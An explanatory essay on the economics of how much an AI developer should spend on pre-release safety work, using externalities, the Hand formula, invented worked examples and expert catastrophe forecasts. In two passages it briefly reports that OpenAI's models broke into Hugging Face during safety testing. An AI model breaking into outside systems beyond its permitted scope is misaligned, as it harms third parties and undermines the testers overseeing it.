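# How much an AI developer should spend on safety before release when the possible harms are catastrophic and have no price

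## Safety work before release and who bears the cost of skipping it

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before releasing a new model, the developer can pay for testing, safeguards, security and research that make harm less likely or less severe. This pre-deployment safety work includes the time spent waiting for results. The possible harms range from ordinary fraud to catastrophes such as an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack on essential services or a loss of human control over AI systems. How much safety work to pay for is partly an engineering question. Economists have also long studied how much the firms behind factories, cars and power stations should spend to prevent harm that will fall mostly on other people, and the same question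 applies to AI developers.

### What a developer can buy

The most familiar safety work before release is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, including dangerous things such as finding security holes in software. Running standard tests is cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. But a single run is weak evidence. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single try to 25% when the system had to succeed consistently over eight tries. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model, compared with $50 million to $100 million to train a frontier model.

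Tests for danger cost more than those tests of general skill. The chief executive of one evaluation company, which had been asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, told Axios that it would have had to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Computing power adds to the cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that tests with modest limits on computing power understate what a model can do, so a developer that economises on the test may get a falsely reassuring result. Thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*.

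A developer can also invite outsiders to red-team the model, using people or automated systems to look for ways to make it misbehave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a rough estimate, which it calls very uncertain, of what independent assessments in general cost: $300,000 to $600,000 for several weeks to a few months of work, $1 million or more for a deeper assessment, and several million dollars a year for continuous access. The cheapest kind buys rather little, since the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. For $1 million or more, auditors would rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and would check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. Time may be scarcer than money. Companies grant access voluntarily, and some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Testers also often share a single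 connection with a cap on its use.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a capable model from doing harm. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use. None of these is reliable alone, so developers layer them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that stronger safeguards may make a system perform worse or help its users less. For example, a filter strict enough to block most dangerous questions about chemistry will also block some questions from students.

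Security work protects the model itself, above all its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Security concerns can delay a model's development. When the developer Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026, it disclosed in its prospectus that it had held back the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

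Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intended. It needs skilled people and computing power, or compute. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, so each percentage point of it cost about $90 million over those six months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that extra compute for safety must come either from customers, who then get less service, or from research on stronger models, which then arrive later. Figures for how much compute developers devote to safety are scarce. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to align very powerful systems over four years. Anthropic reported that safety took 6% of its research and development compute in a sample week in July, but its draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research,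 according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Finally, a developer can release a model more slowly or to fewer people, for instance by starting with a vetted group or offering it only through an online service that the developer can monitor and switch off. The outlay is small, but the lost sales can easily exceed the cost of testing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that caution is especially expensive where the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, but that this advantage may not exist in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. If holding back a new model for a month cost it only 1% of a month's revenue (an invented figure), it would lose $27 million,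 several times the yearly price of the most intensive outside audit.

### When the cost falls on someone else

Askell and colleagues explain the economics with an example from the car industry. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because a brake fault could lengthen their stopping distance. Such a fault endangers pedestrians as well as the people who chose to buy or ride in the car.

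Suppose a car maker can fit a better brake for $50, and that over the car's life the brake prevents on average $30 of injury to people inside the car and $50 of injury to people outside it. Economists call such an average the expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size in money. Buyers who understand brakes will pay $30 extra for the better one. That is less than the brake costs to fit, so the maker leaves it out.

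Skipping the brake has a private cost of $30 to the maker, because buyers pay that much less without it. The social cost, which also includes the cost to others, is $80. The $50 difference is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to an activity and that its price does not reflect. Although nobody is malicious or misinformed, society forgoes $80 of safety that it could have had for $50.

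The classic remedy is for the state to charge for the harm, as the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A tax of $50 on every car with the poorer brake raises the maker's cost of skipping the better one from $30 to $80, so the maker fits the better brake without being ordered to. Economists now call this a Pigouvian tax. To set it, the authority has to know that the harm comes to $50 per car.

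Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that no tax is necessary where the parties can bargain cheaply and their legal rights are clear. Suppose the only outsider at risk is one neighbour, who would pay up to $50 for the better brake. The maker needs only $20 more than its customers offer, so the two can make a deal. If the law instead gave the neighbour a right not to face the danger, the maker would fit the brake because that is cheaper than buying his consent. The law determines who pays, but the road is equally safe in both cases. Coase did not think most real disputes were like this, and much of his essay is about what happens when bargaining is expensive.

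The people at risk from an AI release would find it very expensive to bargain with the developer. Suppose a release imposes an expected harm of $10 on each of 100 million people. The total is $1 billion, but none of them has reason to spend more than $10 to address it, and the developer could not negotiate 100 million separate agreements for $10 each. Each person would also do better to let the others pay, since a safer model protects even those who contributed nothing. Many of them live outside the developer's country. They also don't know what they would be bargaining over because, as Bengio and colleagues write, the developer keeps to itself much of what it knows about safety problems during development and the model's results on internal tests.

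A developer that skips safety work does bear some of the cost. Customers may avoid a product with a bad record, victims may sue and governments may regulate. Askell and colleagues also stress that many of the people who run companies care how their products affect others, so they treat the purely profit-seeking firm as a worst case. But they expect these pressures to be weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers can't inspect a large AI model for safety, just as passengers can't inspect aviation software. Even a well-informed customer, like the car buyer above, pays mainly for his own protection.

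### Why some harms have no price

An unpriced harm is one for which no market price, insurance premium or court award states what avoiding it is worth. Not every externality is unpriced. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the middle of safety testing. Hugging Face was an outsider to those tests, so the harm was an externality. But it is a single company with accounts and lawyers, and it can put a figure on its losses. (The break-in also happened before any release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that a badly aligned model can do its damage during training or internal tests, and some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start earlier.)

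Catastrophic harms can lack a price for three reasons. First, the harm may never have happened. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of human control over AI, so insurers have no past claims to base a premium on, and courts have made no awards. Second, the harm may be spread across many people. If a model makes fraud slightly easier everywhere, the total loss may be enormous, but each victim loses little and cannot show which model, if any, the fraudster used. Economists call this a diffuse harm, and they can estimate what avoiding it is worth only indirectly, such as by asking people what they would pay. Third, the harm may be too large to compensate. After a disaster that killed millions, a court could still name a sum, but no company or insurer could pay it.

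A global catastrophe caused by an AI system might have no precedent, leave victims unable to trace its cause, and do more damage than any company's assets could cover. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Years of good incident records would help an insurer price a new kind of accident, but they wouldn't help with a loss too large for anyone to pay. A lawsuit on behalf of many victims can combine their small individual losses, but only after the event and only against a firm that can pay.

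### Safety knowledge as a public good

A second reason to expect too little safety work, even if developers paid for all the harm their own models did, is that safety work can be a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its producer cannot easily keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is the usual example.

Rivals can use much of the safety knowledge that a developer publishes, such as a training method that makes models harder to misuse. Suppose the research costs $10 million and lowers the expected harm from each of five developers' models by $4 million, for a total benefit of $20 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its own model caused would still gain only $4 million, so it would not do the research unless it could sell the method to the other four. A tax on harm does not solve this problem, but a subsidy or an agreement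 among developers to share the cost might.

Safety work is only partly a public good. A filter built for one model may be useless on another, and two companies cannot use the same researchers and chips at the same time. Some safety research, as Gan notes, also makes models more capable. This gives a developer a selfish reason to pay for it and perhaps to keep it secret. Gan treats safety knowledge as cumulative, so what a company learns early lowers the danger from everything it trains later. But his calculation includes only one company, so it leaves out whatever rivals would gain from the same knowledge.

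The problem also occurs on a small scale with test results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a developer pays for a set of evaluations, an academic group pays to reproduce part of it, and an auditor and a journalist each pay again, because hardly anyone publishes the detailed records that the next team could build on.

### The market failure in the International AI Safety Report

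The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Bengio and colleagues with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries, lists market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to invest in safety, they write, when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. Competition also discourages safety work, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar tradeoff. The law may not correct these incentives, because it is often unclear whether the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it or the user is responsible for a harm.

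The report's wording is cautious throughout, as in its statement that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised". It argues from incentives and does not measure how far actual safety spending falls short. It also makes no policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether developers can correct the failure by themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will test its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Most such measures are voluntary. An earlier study found that companies had kept voluntary commitments unevenly, and outsiders have made few assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because the frameworks are recent and little information is public. Nobody can yet say how much risk voluntary measures remove. This is harder to judge because the frameworks,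 unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. There is also no established procedure for checking, before a release, a developer's own decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

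## The spending rule and the release test

The people an AI release endangers cannot bargain with the developer, so economists ask what safety budget would be best for a social planner. This imaginary decision-maker pays for the safety work and suffers all the harm if a catastrophe follows, so it has no reason to ignore either.

### Minimising the total cost

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, starts from a simple version of this problem. Someone who might cause an accident spends x dollars on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If H is the harm an accident does, in dollars, the best x is the one that minimises

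x + p(x)H

For an AI developer, x is the budget for safety work before deployment, p(x) is the remaining probability of catastrophe after that work, and p(x)H is the remaining expected harm.

Now add one dollar to the budget. The first term rises by a dollar. The second term falls by −p′(x)H, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises (a negative number, because spending lowers the probability). While that fall is worth more than a dollar, the extra dollar reduces the total. Once it is worth less than a dollar, the money would do more good elsewhere. The total is therefore smallest where

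−p′(x)H = 1

Under the marginal rule, a developer should spend on safety until one more dollar lowers expected harm by exactly one dollar. The average return on the budget does not affect this decision. A developer that has spent $100 million to remove $900 million of expected harm has spent well, but it should spend another $10 million if that would remove a further $20 million.

The rule works when each dollar achieves a little less than the one before. In that case, if even the first dollar removes less than a dollar of expected harm, the best budget is zero, however large the expected harm is. But some safety work achieves nothing until it is finished. If a secure data centre of this kind costs $50 million, for example, the developer has to compare the total of spending and expected harm with and without it.

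Expected harm also treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. Shavell's basic model assumes this indifference, known as risk neutrality, but most people would rather avoid the gamble. Markovits objects in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* that precautions usually change the spread of possible losses as well as their average, and that the standard comparison leaves out what people suffer from bearing risk. Counting that suffering would justify a larger budget for a precaution that mainly makes the worst outcomes less likely.

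### The same comparison in negligence law

An American court made much the same comparison in a case about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, a tug in New York Harbor was moving barges when a row of six broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended.

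Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L that would result, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner was at fault if B was less than P times L. Hand put no figures on any of them. He ruled only that it was fair to require an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

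Lawyers call this test the Hand formula. *Sleight of Hand* recounts how Richard Posner, a judge and leading scholar of the economics of law, used the case to give force to his whole economic theory of accident law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the same three considerations, without the algebra, as the main factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

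Read literally, B < PL can justify too much precaution. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a teaching essay, gives the example of a roof that sparks might set alight, with expected damage of $100. One coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and lowers the expected damage to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the last $10. Together the two coats cost $60 and prevent $100 of expected damage, so they pass the test. But the second coat costs three times what it saves, so the owner should stop after one.

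The remedy is to apply the formula to each precaution separately. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, notes that precautions seldom reduce the probability of injury to zero, so P should be the amount by which a precaution reduces that probability. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than this reduction multiplied by H. When each precaution is a single dollar of spending, this is the marginal rule.

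The marginal reading of Hand's rule came from later economists, not from Hand. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, point out that the attendant was either aboard or absent, and that Hand never discussed spending slightly more on a slightly more reliable one.

Their article also identifies a problem when several parties can prevent the same accident. In one example, the expected loss is $100 if nobody acts. The injurer could eliminate it for $60, while the victim could halve it for $40. If the victim has already paid the $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so the injurer has no good reason to spend $60. The total cost is then $90, when the injurer could have prevented the whole loss for $60. The same problem arises with AI. If hospitals and power companies have already paid to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks,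 a developer that considers only the remaining danger may decide its own safeguards aren't worth buying, even where they would have been the cheaper solution from the start. A planner would avoid this by choosing everyone's precautions together.

Other critics dispute what belongs on each side of the comparison. The formula adds up burdens and losses across everyone affected. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues that courts should instead compare individuals in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss. Part of its case is the ethical claim that a large total made of small losses should not automatically outweigh a heavy burden on one person. The choice could matter a great deal for an AI catastrophe, because in a pairwise comparison the $1 billion of expected harm in the earlier bargaining example would count as no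 more than the $10 that each person faces.

Perry (2024) notes that a precaution may itself harm outsiders. A news platform that withholds unconfirmed details about alleged swindlers protects innocent people from defamation, but the real swindlers may find more victims. Perry finds that courts have hardly ever taken such harms into account. By the same reasoning, the burden of an AI developer's precautions includes the benefits people lose when a model is delayed, along with the developer's own expenses.

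### The example release

An invented case makes it possible to put figures through the rule. A developer is about to release a model that, with no further safety work, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Safety work lowers the risk along the curve

p(x) = p₀·exp(−x/k)

where p₀ is the starting risk of 1 in 1,000 and k is $100 million. Each $100 million spent removes about 63% of whatever risk is left, and halving the risk costs about $69 million. The curve is as invented as the other numbers, and real safety work may follow a quite different one.

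The first dollar of safety work removes $10 of expected harm, and each later dollar removes less. The developer should keep spending until another dollar removes only $1 of expected harm, which happens when spending equals k·ln(p₀H/k), where ln is the natural logarithm. Here p₀H/k is $1 billion divided by $100 million, or 10, and ln 10 is about 2.3, so the optimal budget is about $230 million.

| Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total cost |
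|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| $100m | 1 in 2,700 | $368m | $468m |
| $200m | 1 in 7,400 | $135m | $335m |
| $230m | 1 in 10,000 | $100m | $330m |
| $300m | 1 in 20,000 | $50m | $350m |
| $400m | 1 in 55,000 | $18m | $418m |

The total cost to society is only slightly higher if a developer spends $200 million or $300 million instead of the optimal $230 million, but it triples if the developer spends nothing. The optimal budget still leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Spending $400 million would cut that to about 1 in 55,000, but the extra $170 million would remove only $82 million of expected harm.

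If the harm were $10 trillion instead, the optimal budget would rise to $461 million, only twice the original figure. Under this curve, every tenfold increase in H or in the starting risk adds the same $230 million, because that is what it costs to make the risk ten times smaller. This is reassuring for anyone who has to set a budget with only a rough idea of the harm, but it depends on the assumption that each extra dollar keeps removing the same share of the remaining risk. The pattern also stops when the harm falls to $100 billion, where the first dollar spent would remove just one dollar of expected harm and the best budget would be zero.

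Underestimating the harm costs more than overestimating it by the same factor. A developer that expects $10 trillion of harm when the truth is $1 trillion spends $230 million too much but removes an extra $90 million of expected harm, a net loss of $140 million. A developer that expects $1 trillion when the truth is $10 trillion saves $230 million but leaves an extra $900 million of expected harm, a net loss of $670 million. On these numbers, a developer torn between the two estimates should lean towards the higher one unless it thinks the higher one is much less likely.

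### Deciding whether to release at all

The marginal rule determines how much to spend on safety for a model that the developer is going to release. To decide whether to release it, the developer uses the release test, which permits release only if the benefits exceed the remaining expected harm plus the costs still to be paid. In the example, the developer should begin the safety work only if the release would bring more than $330 million in benefits. Benefits, like harms, are counted for everyone, so they include what customers gain beyond the price they pay. The ordinary cost of running the model is subtracted from the benefits.

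The difference between the two decisions is clearest when money can remove only part of the risk. Suppose that half the starting risk comes from failures that no available safeguard can prevent. Safety work can then remove at most $500 million of the $1 billion of expected harm, so the marginal rule gives a smaller budget of $161 million. When the developer stops spending, $100 million of the removable harm remains, along with the $500 million that safety work can't remove. The right safety budget is therefore smaller even though the model is more dangerous to release.

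After the developer has bought every safeguard worth buying, $600 million of expected harm remains, which it would miss if it looked only at its budget. Before it spends anything on safety, the expected benefits of release must exceed $761 million, the sum of the remaining harm and the $161 million of safety spending. Once the developer has spent the $161 million, the threshold falls to $600 million, because that money is gone whether or not the release goes ahead.

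Suppose the benefits are $700 million. The developer should not start. If it did, perhaps because it expected larger benefits, it should still release the model at the end, because the benefits exceed the remaining expected harm of $600 million. This holds only if the safety work did not reveal a higher risk. If testing showed the irremovable risk to be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the remaining expected harm would be $1.1 billion, and the developer should hold the model back, however much it had already spent. A developer whose safety work includes testing must therefore be willing not to release.

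Shavell draws the same distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver chooses how attentively to drive and how many trips to make. Each trip is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that remains despite that care. The release test applies this condition to a developer deciding on a single release.

Negligence law enforces only part of it. A driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still occur, so when he decides how often to drive, he counts the cost of the care and ignores the remaining harm. He therefore makes too many trips, and the excess matters more as the remaining harm grows. Shavell explains that courts usually judge care alone because they would struggle to determine the right amount of an activity. Weil gives the example of golf. Even a careful player will sometimes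 hit a ball off the course and injure a passer-by, but the golfer doesn't have to count that risk when deciding how often to play, nor does the course's owner when deciding whether to build another course. Strictly applied, the Hand formula could cover the decision to play at all, but Weil writes that courts don't attempt this in practice because they can't measure what a round of golf is worth to the golfer.

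An AI developer could satisfy the Hand formula, by adopting every safeguard whose benefit exceeds its cost, and still release a model that does more harm than good on average. This is most likely when safeguards work badly, because then few are worth buying.

A release test that counts only some of the victims also sets the threshold too low. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π, and a failure costs each company D. If the winner takes everything, a leader that counts only its own possible losses will deploy when the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. A planner counts both companies' losses, which replaces D with 2D. With invented values of $10 billion for I, $100 billion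 for D and 90% for π, the leader deploys for any prize above about $22 billion, while the planner requires a prize above about $33 billion. Counting the public's losses, which the model leaves out, would raise the planner's threshold further.

### Choosing how widely to deploy and how well to defend

Developers have more options than releasing to everyone or to no one. In the earlier case where half the risk is irremovable, a full release would bring $700 million of benefits, too little to justify it. Suppose that a release limited to vetted customers would bring $400 million of benefits with only a fifth of each kind of risk, removable and irremovable. The expected harm would start at $200 million, and spending on safeguards could reduce only half of that. The first dollar of safeguards would remove only one dollar of expected harm, so spending on them would bring no net gain. The limited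 release would still be $200 million better than no release. The best safety measure in this case is to limit access, which doesn't appear in the safety budget, except perhaps as lost sales.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, treats scale and spending as a single decision. His subject is a company that uses AI in its own operations and may suffer a security breach as a result. In the older model that he extends, by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), the company takes the danger as given and decides only how much to spend on defence. Choi's company also decides how widely to deploy the AI, and wider deployment gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. Its profit is

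(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d

The first two terms are the gains from deploying AI at scale α, less organisational costs that rise faster and faster as deployment widens. The gains depend on the AI's capability, θ, and on how ready the company is to use it, μ. The third term is the expected loss from a breach, which is the probability of a breach, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage, λαθ, where λ measures how severe breaches are. The last term is the spending on defence, d. Choi assumes that more capable systems do more damage when compromised because companies give them wider access to data and other systems. If a company can limit that access, the assumption and the results that depend on it do not hold.

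For any given scale, the company follows the marginal rule and adds defence until another dollar reduces its own expected loss by a dollar. If outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the company loses, a planner who counts both losses values each breach at 1 + e times the company's figure. The planner therefore spends more on defence for each unit of deployment and deploys less.

If a regulator can limit deployment but cannot control defence, the company will still defend each unit only as much as suits its own interests. Each unit is then more dangerous than it would be under the planner, so the regulator has to restrict deployment even further. The table applies Choi's formulas with his values for financial services, where θ and μ are 2, λ is 1.25 and e is 1. The quantities are index numbers with no natural unit.

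| Who decides | Deployment | Defence per unit deployed | Total defence | Breach probability | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 1.84 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 63% | −1.22 |
| A planner choosing both | 0.53 | 1.24 | 0.65 | 45% | 0.14 |
| A regulator limiting deployment only | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 63% | 0.03 |

Acting alone, the company spends the most on defence and does the most harm. The planner spends less in total but protects each unit more than twice as well, because it has far less to protect. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence of caution unless one also knows how widely the model is used. The deployment limit prevents most of the loss but achieves only about a quarter of the planner's net benefit. In Choi's healthcare example, where breaches are more severe and losses to outsiders are larger, the planner and the regulator both choose no deployment,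 while the company chooses a deployment level of 1.00.

Better AI can widen the disagreement between the company and the planner. In the financial example, a small increase in capability leads the company to deploy more, because its productivity gain now exceeds the extra security cost. The planner would deploy less, because the security cost and the losses to outsiders together still exceed that gain. Greater capability justifies wider deployment from society's point of view only when θ passes 2.5.

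Choi regards deployment limits as a fallback. He prefers rules that reduce the damage a breach can do, such as restricting each AI system to the data and permissions its task requires. A rule that only compels companies to spend more on security might make breaches rarer without making them less severe.

He uses his numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real deployment. He bases the severity of breaches in each industry on IBM's average breach costs, such as $6.08 million in financial services, but the losses to outsiders are his own assumptions. The model covers one company in one period, with no competitors and with attackers who never adapt. It also concerns ordinary breaches, where a somewhat smaller deployment means somewhat less damage. That may not hold for a catastrophe. If one malicious user is enough to start an epidemic, halving the number of customers could lose much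 of the benefit and leave most of the danger, unless the developer can tell which customers to refuse.

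## Estimating how much risk the money removes

To apply either the marginal rule or the release test, a developer must estimate the chance that this particular release leads to a catastrophe and how far more safety spending would lower that chance. The example release used an assumed starting risk of 1 in 1,000 and an assumed curve for its decline, but nobody has measured either for a real model. The available evidence consists of forecasts for AI as a whole and test results for individual safeguards, and deriving the numbers a developer needs from it takes several disputable steps.

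### From a forecast for the industry to the risk of one release

A forecast is only useful here if it names an event and a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey it ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for two imagined futures. In one, progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Their median answers were:

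| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some insiders give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

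Other surveys used looser questions. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that, before 2050, advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some said too little is known to give a number. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI sets no date. In its question, which Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces, respondents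 assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and estimate the probability that its long-run effect on humanity will be "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The probability and the harm in the spending rule have to refer to the same event. The institute's catastrophe would kill at least 830 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Spread over that many deaths, the $1 trillion of harm in the example release would come to about $1,200 each, so the example must involve a much smaller disaster. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave that a 62% chance. The example's catastrophe is somewhere between the institute's two events in size, and no forecast covers it directly.

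The simplest way to estimate the risk from one release is to divide the industry's risk by the number of releases. Suppose developers make 20 major releases a year, an invented figure, or about 90 between the survey and the end of 2030. The experts' 1% risk for rapid progress then becomes about 1 in 9,000 per release, and their 0.08% for slow progress becomes about 1 in 110,000. Hubinger's 10%, spread over 200 releases in a decade, gives about 1 in 1,900. If nothing else in the example changed, these starting risks would justify safety budgets of about $11 million, zero and $166 million, respectively. The budgets would be larger if the value of harm matched the much deadlier events in the forecasts.

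Few people who make such forecasts would spread the risk evenly across releases, because they expect later models to be more dangerous. Hubinger himself said the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Suppose the risk doubles every year for ten years and still adds up to 10%. Each release in the first year then carries a risk of about 1 in 190,000, and each release in the tenth year about 1 in 380. A developer that used the average risk for every release would spend too much at first and far too little at the end.

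The division also depends on what would happen without the release. The release test should use the difference that releasing this model makes to the chance of a catastrophe anywhere. If rivals are about to sell equally capable models, holding this one back may make little difference. If the release would push rivals to rush out untested models, it may add more danger than the model itself poses. The differences calculated for each model need not add up to the total risk. Suppose an attack requires two particular models. Withholding either one would prevent it, so each release is responsible for the whole risk. If either model were enough for the attack, withholding only one would not reduce the risk.

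Some of the risk doesn't come from releases. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during testing. Dividing all of the risk among released models therefore overstates what holding a release back can achieve. The division also understates the starting risk, because forecasters presumably expect developers to keep doing some safety work, whereas the starting risk in the example assumes no further work. If a typical release already gets $100 million of safety work, then on the example's curve a share of 1 in 9,000 implies a starting risk of about 1 in 3,300.

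A record of safe releases can't soon show that the risk of catastrophe is very small. After n releases without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the average risk per release is below about 3/n. Three hundred safe releases would rule out a risk above 1 in 100 at that confidence level. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000, and by then the early models would be poor evidence about the latest ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and this arithmetic gives her complaint some force. But for the same reason, a developer can't show that its risk is negligible. A developer that can't find a defensible probability needs a different criterion.

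### How the shape of the curve changes the budget

The second estimate is the risk-reduction curve, which shows how the remaining probability of catastrophe changes with safety spending. In the example, the curve's steepness depends on k, the amount of spending that removes 63% of the remaining risk. A larger k means safety work is less effective. The table varies k and keeps everything else as before, including the initial $1 billion of expected harm.

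| k | Best safety budget | Expected harm left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $46m | $10m | $56m |
| $100m | $230m | $100m | $330m |
| $200m | $322m | $200m | $522m |
| $368m | $368m | $368m | $736m |
| $500m | $347m | $500m | $847m |
| $1,000m | $0 | $1,000m | $1,000m |

When safety work is half as effective as the developer thought, the best budget rises from $230 million to $322 million. An argument that safeguards work rather badly may therefore be a reason to spend more on them. Very effective work removes most of the harm for little money, and very ineffective work isn't worth buying, so the budget is largest in between, where each dollar still removes more than a dollar of expected harm but many dollars are needed. On this curve, the budget peaks when k is the starting expected harm divided by e (about 2.718), or $368 million.

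At k = $1 billion, the first dollar spent on safety removes only a dollar of expected harm, so the best budget is zero. All $1 billion of expected harm remains, so the model passes the release test only if its benefits exceed $1 billion, compared with $330 million in the original example. A developer without useful safeguards has to consider delaying release or limiting access instead.

In this example, underestimating how well safety work reduces risk costs more than overestimating it. If a developer believes k is $1 billion, it spends nothing, and if k is really $100 million, society bears $670 million more than it had to. If the developer believes k is $100 million when it is really $1 billion, it spends $230 million to remove only $206 million of expected harm, a loss of about $25 million.

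The value of k may depend on how well the developer can identify dangerous tasks. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, ozziegooen suggests reserving expensive, very safe systems for the under 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. A developer that could identify those tasks in advance could buy most of the protection for a small part of the cost.

All these figures assume that every $100 million removes the same share of the remaining risk. A slower curve is just as easy to write down:

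p(x) = p₀/(1 + x/k)

With k at $100 million, the first dollar again removes $10 of expected harm, but progress soon slows.

| Safety spending | Expected harm left, original curve | Expected harm left, slower curve |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| $100m | $368m | $500m |
| $200m | $135m | $333m |
| $400m | $18m | $200m |
| $900m | $0.1m | $100m |

On the slower curve, the best budget is where 1 + x/k equals the square root of p₀H/k. That is the square root of 10, or about 3.16, which gives a budget of $216 million, close to the original curve's $230 million. The choice of curve matters much more when the harm is larger. If the harm is $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the original curve gives $461 million and the slower one $900 million.

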